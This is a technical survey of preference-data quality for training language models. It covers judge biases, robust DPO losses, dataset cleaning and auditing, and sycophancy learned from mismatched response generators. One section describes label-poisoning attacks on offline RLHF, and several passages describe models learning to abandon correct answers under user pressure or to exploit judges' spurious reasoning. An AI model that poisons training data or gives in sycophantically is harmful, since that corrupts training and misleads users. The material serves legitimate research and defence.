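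Zarei and colleagues found that letting the judge declare a tie increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings, counting a tie in only one order as a disagreement. Ties helped when the judge rated four criteria separately and wrote an analysis before each verdict. The tie option and the analysis together reduced disagreement by 44–65%, but only 9–29% of the verdict pairs then had a consistent winner. At those rates, a dataset of 125,000 pairs would yield between 11,000 and 37,000 labels per criterion. The summaries in this test were close paraphrases of similar length, so a dataset of ordinary training pairs should lose fewer labels.

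Judges that rate one response at a time also have an order bias, towards certain positions in the list of possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested averaging ten ratings with the scores listed in balanced orders. This improved agreement with people in eight of twelve cases, compared with averaging ten ratings in one fixed order. All eight cases involved the most biased judges. The other four were inconclusive, so the extra ratings may not be worthwhile for a judge with a weak bias.

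Length is harder to separate from quality. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, even though winners were only about 14 words longer than losers on average. When the researchers made the summarizing models revise their drafts until a word counter accepted the length, the longer summary won 57%. Some of the original 74% may have been deserved, because a longer summary can hold more facts, but the study had no human labels to check this. One model met the length limit on its first try only 7% of the time, so this correction can require repeated revision, which can alter a summary's content. If the responses can't be changed, a team can instead drop pairs until the longer response wins about as often as it does in a human-labelled sample.

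Li and colleagues had another model remove the formatting from responses but keep their meaning. This reduced the leakage score, which measures a judge's preference for related models, from 17.5% to 9.8% for one pair of models and from 18.8% to 14.5% for another. Removing style had a similar effect, and changing only the wording had a smaller one. These figures measure how much formatting contributes to that preference, not formatting bias as a whole, but they show that a rewrite can change verdicts.

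Judges don't always prefer their own output. GPT-OSS-120b, which both wrote and judged summaries for Zarei and colleagues, showed no overall preference for its own. Where the bias exists, instructions may not remove it. Li and colleagues tested corrections on human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a model related to the judge. They measured how much more often the judge wrongly favoured the related model than wrongly rejected it. Changing the prompt left this gap at about 18 points, and paraphrasing the responses didn't help either. Calibration on a held-out set reduced it to 7. *DIAL* (2026) first estimates order effects, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to bring several judges into line with people.

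### A loss for random errors

Even a corrected judge makes mistakes. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derived a change to the DPO loss that can cancel the average effect of these mistakes if they are random and their rate is known.

Let e be the share of pairs with flipped labels, L a pair's DPO loss under the correct label, and L′ its loss under the wrong one. The trainer can't tell which label is correct, but it can compute the loss both ways. Suppose it multiplies the loss under the given label by a and the loss under the opposite label by b, then adds them. A correct label gives aL + bL′, and a flipped one gives aL′ + bL. The average over random flips is

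$$[(1-e)a + eb]\,L + [ea + (1-e)b]\,L'$$

This equals L if the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0. The solution is a = (1−e)/(1−2e) and b = −e/(1−2e), which gives the robust loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{given}} - e\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{opposite}}}{1-2e}$$

In the earlier DPO example, the loss was 0.13 under one label and 2.13 under the other. At a flip rate of 30%, a is 1.75 and b is −0.75. The robust loss is then −1.37 if the label is correct and 3.63 if it isn't. The average is 0.7 × (−1.37) + 0.3 × 3.63 = 0.13, the same as the original loss under the correct label.

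The individual values vary much more than the original losses, so the trainer needs more pairs to average them. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the error in the policy's parameters grows by a factor of 1/(1−2e). Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, reaching the same bound takes 1/(1−2e)² times as many pairs.

| Flip rate | a | b | Error factor | Data factor | Clean pairs equivalent to 125,000 |
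|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.125 | −0.125 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 80,000 |
| 30% | 1.75 | −0.75 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 20,000 |
| 40% | 3 | −2 | 5 | 25 | 5,000 |

When e is 50%, the labels are random and the formula divides by zero. The derivation also assumes that every pair is equally likely to be flipped, but judges err more often on near ties. In practice, trainers don't know e exactly, so they try several values and keep the one that works best on held-out data.

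### Why the loss can't remove a consistent bias

The cancellation depends on correct labels for similar pairs. Judge A, the length-biased judge from the earlier example, flips 20% of labels on average, but it flips every label on near ties where the shorter response is better. With e set to the average, the robust loss on such a pair is 1.33L′ − 0.33L, so the policy learns the wrong preference more strongly than it would under ordinary DPO.

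The DPO gradient shows why random label flips and flips that follow length have different effects. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed log-linear policies, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. If v is the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and m is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, the gradient for the pair is −βσ(−m)v. Flipping the label changes it to βσ(m)v. Because σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, the flip always adds βv to the gradient, whatever the policy's current weights. Random flips draw v from across the dataset, so their sum opposes the overall preference and mainly weakens it. When flips follow length, v points in a common direction, and their sum turns the policy towards longer responses.

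No adjustment based on the labels alone can undo a judge's bias. Labels from a judge that favours length can look exactly like labels from an accurate judge whose users like long answers. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as human labels or pairs that differ in length but not in content. Order bias is the exception because the order of existing responses, unlike their length, can be randomized, which turns the bias into random error.

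### How much random flips lower the results

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in a dialogue dataset and a summarization dataset. They trained two small models on each version of each dataset and had GPT-5 compare the trained models with the same models before preference training. These are the average win rates over the four combinations of model and dataset.

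| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.7% | 69.7% | 59.7% |
| Conservative DPO | 73.7% | 68.0% | 59.8% |
| Robust DPO | 84.3% | 79.5% | 75.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 84.5% | 82.6% | 75.8% |
| UDPO | 86.3% | 85.0% | 76.8% |

Ordinary DPO lost 7 points with 20% of the labels flipped and 17 points with 40%, though it still beat the starting model. Even the data in the first column isn't clean. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 20–40% of the pairs in real preference datasets are noisy, which may explain why the robust losses help even without added flips. If 20% of the original labels are wrong, flipping 40% of all labels at random leaves 44% wrong.

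Conservative DPO adds the loss under the opposite label, whereas robust DPO subtracts it. Adding it makes the policy less confident but doesn't cancel the effect of flipped labels, and conservative DPO did no better than DPO. The other two losses reduce the influence of pairs that contradict the policy. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced Dr. DPO, which needs no estimate of the flip rate. At a typical setting, a pair to which the policy assigns a probability of 0.88 gets about seven times the weight of one at 0.12.

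UDPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses the loss

$$-\log\frac{e^{m} + a}{e^{m} + 1}$$

where a is now the assumed flip rate divided by one minus that rate. Its gradient fades to zero on pairs that the policy ranks firmly the other way. They prove that it still has the right optimum if the assumed rate is too high, so a cautious guess is enough. But the proof assumes that one response in every pair is always the better one, which isn't true of near ties. A loss that ignores labels the policy strongly disputes may also ignore a correct label that contradicts an old habit.

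### Removing and relabelling doubtful pairs

Another option is to clean the dataset before training. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of doing this on four datasets. They trained Llama3-8B with DPO on each cleaned version and used a separate reward model as the gold evaluator to score its responses. The table gives the average score for some of the methods, which flag a pair when the judges disagree with its label.

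| Who flags the pair | Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o | Remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o | Flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Most of six reward models | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six reward models | Flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six reward models | Remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

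Removing the pairs flagged by a majority vote gave the best score on every dataset. Flipping their labels instead was worse each time, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it gave half the score of the uncleaned data. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged HelpSteer2 pairs, they found many with vague prompts or missing information. Neither response to such a prompt is worth learning from, so a new label doesn't help. Some flagged labels were also correct, so flipping them made them wrong. When two responses were equally harmful, a single judge still had to choose one, so it kept about half of these pairs by chance. A committee tended to disagree about these pairs and drop them.

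For methods that need a fixed cutoff, the researchers recommend removing 20–30% of the pairs, but the evidence for that range is mixed. On UltraFeedback, removing the pairs with the smallest reward gap lowered the gold score at every cutoff from 10% to 40%, even though GPT-4o often preferred the resulting model. A majority vote has the same weakness as the strict judges in the previous section. If all six reward models favour long responses, the vote will remove pairs in which a short response rightly won.

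Near ties are good candidates for removal even when their labels are correct, since DPO gives a narrow win the same weight as a decisive one. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained on judgments about which of two preferences was stronger. Sampling every preference equally gave the highest accuracy on test pairs, but favouring strong preferences gave better responses. Getting more weak preferences right at the expense of strong ones can therefore make the policy worse.

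People can relabel the doubtful pairs if there are few enough of them. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label every pair, then fitted a reward model to those labels and ranked the pairs by how strongly it agreed with them. They flipped the labels it contradicted most, sent the next group to people, kept the labels it firmly supported, and repeated the process. This matched full human labelling on two datasets with 6–7% of the human effort. At a minute per pair, labelling 125,000 pairs this way would take people about 125 to 146 hours instead of a working year. Xu and colleagues flipped labels more selectively than Yeh and Li did, and left the less extreme cases to people.

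Such a ranking finds labels that go against the general pattern. If the language model consistently favoured longer responses, that preference is part of the pattern, and the reward model will firmly support the biased labels. Xu and colleagues do ask people to check some of the firmly supported labels, but the labels they check make up less than 0.1% of the dataset.

### Checking a sample by hand

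The final check should therefore use a random sample of all the labels, not only the doubtful ones. The reviewers should judge each pair without seeing the judge's verdict, with the responses in random order. Comparing error rates between groups is more informative than the overall error rate. If a judge errs at random on 20% of pairs, about 20% of its labels will be wrong whether they favour the longer response or the shorter one. For judge A, 29% of the labels that favour the longer response would be wrong, and none of those that favour the shorter one. A sample of 1,000 pairs is easily large enough to show that difference. The same comparison works for formatting, the model that wrote the response and the type of prompt.

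### Deliberately poisoned labels

A person can plant errors in a fixed dataset, even though no policy is searching for the judge's errors. Someone who supplies labels, or who can edit the file, may flip the ones that do the most damage. Yang and colleagues show how this could work for log-linear policies. Each flip adds a known term, βv, to the gradient, so an attacker can calculate its effect without training. The attacker then searches for a small set of flips whose effects add up to a chosen target. The researchers tested two search methods on synthetic data and on a dataset of human preferences, and derived conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed.

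Adding new pairs may be a less efficient attack. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses how many pairs an attacker must add to steer DPO to a chosen policy, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that the number may have to be large. The second paper also proposes versions of DPO designed to withstand a limited number of hostile label flips, because earlier robust losses for fixed datasets dealt with random noise.

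Checking a random sample by hand is a poor defence against this kind of attack. If someone flipped 0.5% of 125,000 labels, a sample of 1,000 would contain about five of them. Those five would not stand out among the 200 ordinary mistakes expected from a judge with a 20% error rate. Recording who supplied each label and comparing error rates between suppliers offers a better chance of finding them.

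Online training is also vulnerable to bad labels. Attackers can target online preference feedback, or poison the comparisons used to train a scalar reward model before the online run begins. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested random rather than deliberate label flips, comparing DPO with PPO, an online method older than GRPO, on the task of writing positive film reviews. With clean labels, both methods reached an average score of 0.99 out of 1. With 40% of the labels flipped, DPO fell to 0.88, and PPO, using a reward model trained on the same flipped labels, fell to 0.78. The robust loss raised DPO's score back to 0.99 and PPO's to 0.94. On this small task, bad labels did at least as much harm through a reward model used online as they did when DPO trained on them directly.

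## Biases that enter a fixed dataset through its responses

The label on a preference pair marks one response as better, but DPO moves the policy towards everything that distinguishes that response from the other. If better responses also tend to be longer, more heavily formatted or quicker to give in to the user, the policy can learn those traits even when every label is correct. The effect is easiest to see in datasets that developers built without a judge.

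### Delta learning

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) replaced the judge with a rule in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. A larger and a smaller model from the same family answer each prompt, and the larger model's response always counts as chosen. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two responses. They tested the rule on the prompts of Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for training chat models, in which GPT-4o scores responses from much larger models at a cost of about $10,000. The table gives the results for one 8-billion-parameter model after DPO on each dataset.

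| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Tülu 3 data with GPT-4o labels | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over Qwen 2.5 1.5B, size labels | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen responses, GPT-4o labels | 62.9 |

GPT-4o's labels differed from the size rule's on about one pair in five, but switching to them barely changed the average. The switch did make the trained model's responses about 200 characters longer on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, probably because GPT-4o favours long responses.

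The trained model also outscored both of the models that wrote its data. A controlled test shows how this can happen. Geng and colleagues started with a small Llama model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per response. When they trained it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two, the average rose to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Reversing the pairs instead lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it at 6.1. Training the model to imitate the three-heading responses lowered the average to 4.4. DPO had taught the model the direction of the difference between the paired responses. A bias in a fixed dataset can therefore grow well beyond anything in the data, even though no judge ever rewards the result.

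Geng and colleagues also analysed a simplified case in which the two generators (the models that write the responses) and the policy are all linear classifiers. If θ_c and θ_r are the weights of the stronger and weaker generator, the average update is proportional to

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

Whatever the two generators have in common, including shared mistakes, cancels out in the update. Their differences remain, whether or not they relate to quality. The policy improves if the useful part of the difference outweighs the part that reinforces the policy's own errors, which is usually the case with many dimensions and randomly drawn generators. For a policy that is 80% accurate and generators that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of generator pairs improve the policy once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. But real models don't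 differ at random. A habit such as heavy formatting recurs across responses, and the update pushes the policy in the same direction each time.

The larger model can also be worse in some respects. Qwen 2.5 3B averages 58 on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, while the 1.5B model averages 71. Training on this pair lowered the policy's score from 90 to 75. Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy learned the weakness from the difference between the two models. Their other runs only partly support this, because the score also fell to 82 with a Llama pair whose larger model is more resistant, and to 79 with the original Tülu 3 data. They think the prompts caused some of the loss.

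### How well a generator's habits predict the label

In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci and colleagues worked out how much a spurious feature gives away. Let p_c be the share of chosen responses that have the feature and p_r the share of rejected ones. Someone who sees only this feature could guess that the response with it is the chosen one, and toss a coin when both or neither have it. If the feature is more common among rejected responses, the guess goes the other way. The guesses are right with probability

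$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|p_c - p_r|}{2}$$

Suppose 80% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones contain a numbered list, and the two responses in a pair are independent. Only the chosen response has a list in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, and only the rejected one does in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. A rule that picks the response with a list, and flips a coin when both or neither has one, would be right on the 56% and on half of the remaining 38%, for a total of 75%. A Bradley–Terry reward model based only on whether a response contains a list would score a response with a list ln(56/6) ≈ 2.2 points higher than one without.

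The formula holds even without the independence that the published proof assumes, because the share of pairs where only the chosen response has the feature, minus the share where only the rejected one does, always equals p_c − p_r.

Collecting more pairs from the same two generators doesn't shrink the gap, and an overall average can hide it. If the chosen generator uses lists in 80% of maths answers and 30% of chat answers, and the rejected generator uses them in 30% and 80%, both use lists in 55% of an evenly mixed dataset. Lists don't predict the label across the whole dataset, but they predict 75% of the labels within each type of prompt. The policy sees the prompt, so it can learn to favour lists in maths answers and avoid them in chat answers.

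Using many generators helps keep any one generator's habits from predicting the label, if each writes both chosen and rejected responses. When a model that often uses lists writes the chosen response in half of the pairs and the rejected one in the other half, the differences in list use cancel out. A judge that selects on quality alone produces this mix, unless the feature correlates with quality across the pool, as length does if stronger models write longer answers. When one model writes both responses, as in online training and the original DPO recipe, the pair has no differences between generators, so only the judge's choices can make a feature correlate with the label.

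### One pair of generators against many

Curci and colleagues tested the effect of the responses using the preference dataset for a small OLMo 2 model, in which a language model had ranked responses from many generators. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with new ones from a single pair of models, Qwen3-4B (chosen) and Qwen3-0.6B (rejected), then trained six models on each version. Training on the original data raised every model's average benchmark score, by a mean of 2.2 points. Training on the single-pair data raised three models' scores and lowered the other three, for a mean change of −0.4 points. During training, however, the models ranked the chosen response above the rejected one about 27% more often on the single-pair data than on the original, so they had learned to predict the labels without getting better at the tasks on average.

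Length explains some of this. The chosen response was longer in 82% of the Qwen pairs, compared with 55% of the original pairs. But two OLMo 2 generator pairs with no such length gap also gave poor results. Curci and colleagues therefore trained a classifier that excluded length and used eleven formatting features, such as bold text, bullet points and boxed answers. They used two generator pairs' responses to grade-school maths problems, and one of the pairs was an OLMo 2 pair. The classifier's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly picked chosen response above a randomly picked rejected one, was 83% for one generator pair and 100% for the other.

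The researchers then added more generators but still used no judge. In a seven-model pool, each model wrote only chosen or only rejected responses. For a nine-model pool, they sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark score, and models in the middle tier wrote chosen responses in some pairs and rejected responses in others. The table shows the change in average benchmark score.

| Trained model | Average single pair | Seven generators | Nine generators | Original judged data |
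|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Data from nine generators beat the average single pair for three of the four models, but never matched the judged data. These experiments are consistent with the theory but don't prove it, because nobody removed the formatting differences and retrained. They also conflict with the results of Geng and colleagues, whose single pair matched judged data on both a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and the Tülu 3 model. The two studies used different generators and mostly different starting models, and neither explains the disagreement. Learning rate may be part of the reason. Curci and colleagues found that rates suited to the judged data often caused severe losses on single-pair data, so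 they searched lower rates for the single-pair data.

### Sycophancy from neutral data

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, which, unlike formatting, isn't visible in the responses. They measured how often a model that had answered a multiple-choice question correctly switched to a wrong answer after the user objected with something like "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again". They used 1,000 questions and eleven such objections, none of which suggested another answer.

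They applied the test to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model. Roughly half of its DPO pairs are labelled by model size, with Qwen3-32B writing the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. A GPT judge labelled the rest.

| Training after the starting model | Correct answers given up |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on the full dataset | 31.6% |
| DPO on size-labelled pairs only | 38.1% |
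| DPO on size-labelled pairs, labels reversed | 0.6% |
| DPO on GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| Imitation of the chosen responses, without DPO | 21.3% |

The rate stayed at 33.0% after the model's later reinforcement learning.

The dataset contains no open examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of it consists of multi-turn conversations. A keyword search followed by an automated check found eleven of these in which the user corrected a fact, and in none did the chosen response abandon a correct answer to please the user. A language model that was not shown the labels also rated how far each response endorsed the user's position. About 6% of both chosen and rejected responses endorsed it. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that response was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. These figures suggest that the labels should have taught the policy to correct users.

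The difference between the generators offers an explanation. On the same test, Qwen3-32B gave up 13.6% of its correct answers and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. If p_C and p_R are the probabilities with which the two generators write a response y to prompt x, the reward that best predicts the labels under the Bradley–Terry model is

$$r(x,y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

This reward measures how typical a response is of one generator compared with the other, so quality matters only to the extent that it differs between them. Giving in to the user earns roughly ln(13.6/0.6), or 3.1 points, and would earn about −3.1 if the labels were reversed.

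Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models on different generator pairs, and the logarithm of this ratio accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. The ratio matters more than the level. Llama-3.1-8B gave up 45% of its correct answers, but pairing it with a 3B model that gave up 26% left the trained model at 13.8%, close to where it started. The formula doesn't explain how a policy learns to give in to objections when the prompts it trains on hardly ever contain one.

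To find the pairs responsible for sycophancy, the researchers compared each pair's effect on the model's internal activations with the change that DPO had caused. Removing 60,000 of the pairs this method identified had little effect on sycophancy, although in earlier work by the method's inventors, removing 30,000 pairs had cut a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. Another method picked the 25,000 pairs that should have encouraged sycophancy most, but with Olmo 3's training settings they raised it no more than 25,000 random pairs did. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. If so, the filtering methods in the previous section won't help, because they remove individual bad labels.

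Using GPT-judged pairs helped more. They raised sycophancy by less than half as much as the full dataset did, probably because their responses came from 23 models. A test on the Tülu 3 model gave consistent results. DPO on its original GPT-judged data lowered the sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%, while DPO on new responses from the two Qwen3 models to the same prompts raised it to 27.0%. Judged data is still likely to transfer some sycophancy where stronger models both write better responses and give in to users more often, because even a perfectly accurate judge would then pick the more sycophantic model's responses for their quality.

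Even when the judge's labels are right, the policy can learn from differences between authors that no label refers to. This is a second gap, after the chance errors on rare responses, in the claim that offline training mainly needs unbiased labels.

### How Olmo 3 built its preference data

*Olmo 3* used pairs labelled by model size because its models had little left to gain from imitation. Training the reasoning model to imitate more Qwen3-32B responses made it worse, but training it on pairs that set the same kind of response against a much weaker one made it better. For the chat models, the team also wanted pairs labelled by a judge. Training on their first version of these pairs, which used a newer GPT judge and stronger generators, gave an average of 55.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 55.5 for their previous dataset. They suspected that nearly all the responses were now good,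 so the pairs contained too little contrast.

Including responses from weaker models in each set that the judge scored raised the average to 56.3. Also using the worst response in each set as the rejected one raised it to 57.4. Size-labelled pairs alone reached 57.6, and combining them with the judged pairs reached 60.4. Size-labelled pairs were better for maths (79.1 against 72.6 on the MATH benchmark), judged pairs were better for following instructions (82.3 against 78.6 on IFEval), and the combined data beat both on both tests.

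The changes that increased contrast may also have widened the gaps in style and behaviour, because weak models now wrote more of the rejected responses. A team that wants strong contrast therefore has more reason to check how else the chosen and rejected responses differ.

Length was one such difference. In a fifth of the pairs, the chosen response was longer than the rejected one by more than about 540 tokens, whether the label came from GPT or from model size. In the chat and multi-turn parts of the data, the developers kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. After DPO, the resulting model wrote much shorter answers than the version without length control and scored lower on some benchmarks, especially in maths, but the developers preferred it when they read its answers. After reinforcement learning, it became the better model. Its scores rose more steadily than those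 of the other version, which tended to become unstable earlier. The developers suggest that a concise model makes better use of the fixed number of tokens allowed during reinforcement learning. They give no scores for this comparison.

Length control left other differences between the generators in place. The sycophancy results above come from the dataset that already had the 100-token limit.

### Auditing the finished dataset

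Bias tests on the judge can't detect these problems, so the finished dataset needs a separate audit. The audit requires a record of which model wrote each response.

The check that takes the least work is a simple classifier that uses only the length and formatting of the two responses in each pair to guess which one was chosen. It should be tested on prompts it hasn't seen, separately for maths, code, chat and any other large category, because opposite gaps can cancel in the total. With 1,000 test pairs, chance rarely moves the accuracy more than about three points from 50%. If a single feature predicts 60% of the labels, the response it favours is chosen 60% of the time and rejected 40%, a gap of 20 percentage points.

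The classifier's accuracy can be high even when the dataset has no fault. If the prompt asks for the answer in a box and the weaker model often omits it, the box is a fair sign of quality. A flawed dataset can also produce a low accuracy, since the classifier uses only the features on its list. A more powerful classifier that takes in the full text wouldn't solve this, because it would also pick up real differences in quality.

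Traits that don't show in the text can be measured by running behavioural tests on the generators. Each side's rate is the average of its generators' rates, weighted by how many responses each model wrote. For example, if 60% of the chosen responses come from a model that gives in to objections 14% of the time and 40% from one that does so 7% of the time, the chosen side averages 11.2%. If the rejected responses come in equal parts from models with rates of 7% and 1%, that side averages 4%. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the two averages is 1.0, compared with 3.1 for the two Qwen3 generators of Olmo 3.

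Measuring a low rate requires a large test. With only 100 questions, Qwen3-0.6B would most likely never give in, and the ratio would be undefined. The wording of the objection matters even more. When the objection named a specific wrong answer, Qwen3-0.6B gave in 59% of the time and Qwen3-32B 54%, so a test with only that wording would have revealed no risk. The check can also fail when the rates are measured accurately. Qwen3-14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B (5.3% versus 6.7%), yet training with Qwen3-14B's responses as the chosen ones raised the policy's rate from 12.5% to 24.5%.

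A swapped-label control trains one model on the pairs as they are and another on the same pairs with every label reversed. If a behaviour rises in the first model and falls in the second, the difference between chosen and rejected responses is driving it. If it changes in the same direction in both, the prompts or the training settings are more likely to be the cause. The heading experiment and the sycophancy study both used this control.

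Results from the model trained on reversed labels should be interpreted cautiously, because it also learns to prefer worse answers. In the sycophancy study, its accuracy on the full question set was 39%, compared with 58% for the model trained on the original labels, partly because its long answers ran into the token limit. If the reversed model rarely shows a behaviour, that may be a side effect of it getting worse overall. Reversing the labels also can't do much to reduce a behaviour that starts near zero. Finally, the control shows only that the difference between the chosen and rejected responses matters, not which part of that difference.

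**A small trial run.** The most direct test is to train on part of the data and run behavioural tests on the resulting policy. The sample mustn't be too small. Blank and colleagues trained on random subsets of Olmo 3's size-labelled pairs:

| Pairs in the trial | Correct answers given up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

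A trial with 10,000 pairs would have found a rise of 1.8 points, which a test of 1,000 answers can't reliably distinguish from chance. Two or three trials of increasing size are more informative, because they show whether the rate is climbing. Stopping early doesn't solve the problem. *Olmo 3* reports that some chat and reasoning scores peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, by which point most of the sycophancy had already appeared.

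The tests also need cases where the starting model doesn't already show the behaviour almost every time, so that an increase can be detected. When objections named a wrong answer, the model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after. A team relying on those objections would have concluded that DPO did no harm. A trial that ends with DPO can also mislead about later training stages, as the length-controlled model's lower scores did.

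If the audit finds a problem, changing who writes the responses is more promising than deleting suspicious pairs, which probably won't fix it. For example, the dataset could use more generators and let each write on both sides. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing generators with similar levels of sycophancy, or letting a judge select from a large pool. The result for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B is a reason to repeat the trial run after any such change, even when the generators' measured sycophancy rates match.

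## Choosing a judge for online training

Teams often choose a judge for online training by its static accuracy on a public benchmark, because the responses it will score don't exist yet. Several studies have trained policies with judges of known accuracy, and the most accurate judge often didn't produce the best policy.

### More accurate judges, worse policies

Raychev and colleagues ran a direct test on creative writing. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story had more votes, and used the result as the gold evaluator. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used it to relabel other story pairs, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels. At each size, they trained an answer-only version directly on the correct verdicts and a thinking version with GRPO to reason its way to them. They then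 used these judges to train Qwen3 policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO, mostly for about 460 steps.

At every size, the thinking judge agreed with the gold evaluator on more of the fixed pairs than the answer-only judge did. But in seven of eight matched settings, the gold evaluator preferred the policy trained with the answer-only judge. The table gives the gap between the two policies' best checkpoints in Elo points, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons.

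| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

More training can also make a judge more accurate but less useful for improving a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved seven checkpoints of a 4B thinking judge as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. Training with the 79.2% checkpoint produced a better policy than training with the final checkpoint.

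Policies trained with thinking judges also declined more after their peak, losing an average of 130 points by the end of the run, compared with 60 for policies trained with answer-only judges. In one run with a 4B policy and a 4B thinking judge, the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 502 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating under its own judge kept rising.

Raychev and colleagues suggest that where a judge makes mistakes matters as well as how many it makes. The effect of a wrong label depends on the pair, as with flipped labels in a fixed dataset, but in online training the pairs come from the current policy rather than the test set. Their trainer also discarded pairs if the judge's preference changed when the order was swapped, so different judges left different pairs to train on. They didn't measure how much either effect contributed.

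The evidence for answer-only judges is weaker than seven wins out of eight suggests. Only five of the eight intervals exclude zero, and they don't account for variation between repeated training runs. The gold evaluator is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may favor the same kinds of answers as the answer-only judges. When the much larger Qwen3-235B compared outputs from two of the settings, the answer-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive. A high gold rating also didn't guarantee varied writing. In the setting with a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak opened with the same line.

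The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the experiment can't show that reasoning itself does harm. Liu, Yu and colleagues found the opposite ranking in their GRPO runs. The result is still a clear reason for caution about static accuracy, because the same gold evaluator defined both the judges' accuracy and the policies' quality, yet the two rankings differed.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

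*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two judges with nearly equal scores on three benchmarks: 74.7, 88.5 and 65.1 for RRM-32B, and 74.1, 87.9 and 65.2 for Qwen3-14B. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training the same 8B policy with PPO. The reward was +1 if the judge preferred the policy's response to a reference response from another model, and −1 otherwise. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. But the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, code, instruction following and general chat, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

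Lai and colleagues looked for an explanation in the judges' written reasoning. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge picks the better reply for its bullet points rather than its kindness. They call this spurious correctness. They used Gemini-3-Pro to compare the reasoning behind each correct verdict with a reference explanation. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had the wrong reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. They argue that a policy can learn to exploit such reasons, for instance by adding bullet points without becoming kinder.

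The fidelity score is the share of test pairs on which the judge's verdict and reasoning are both right. Across the judges tested, it correlated with the trained policy's performance at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark. Ordinary accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38.

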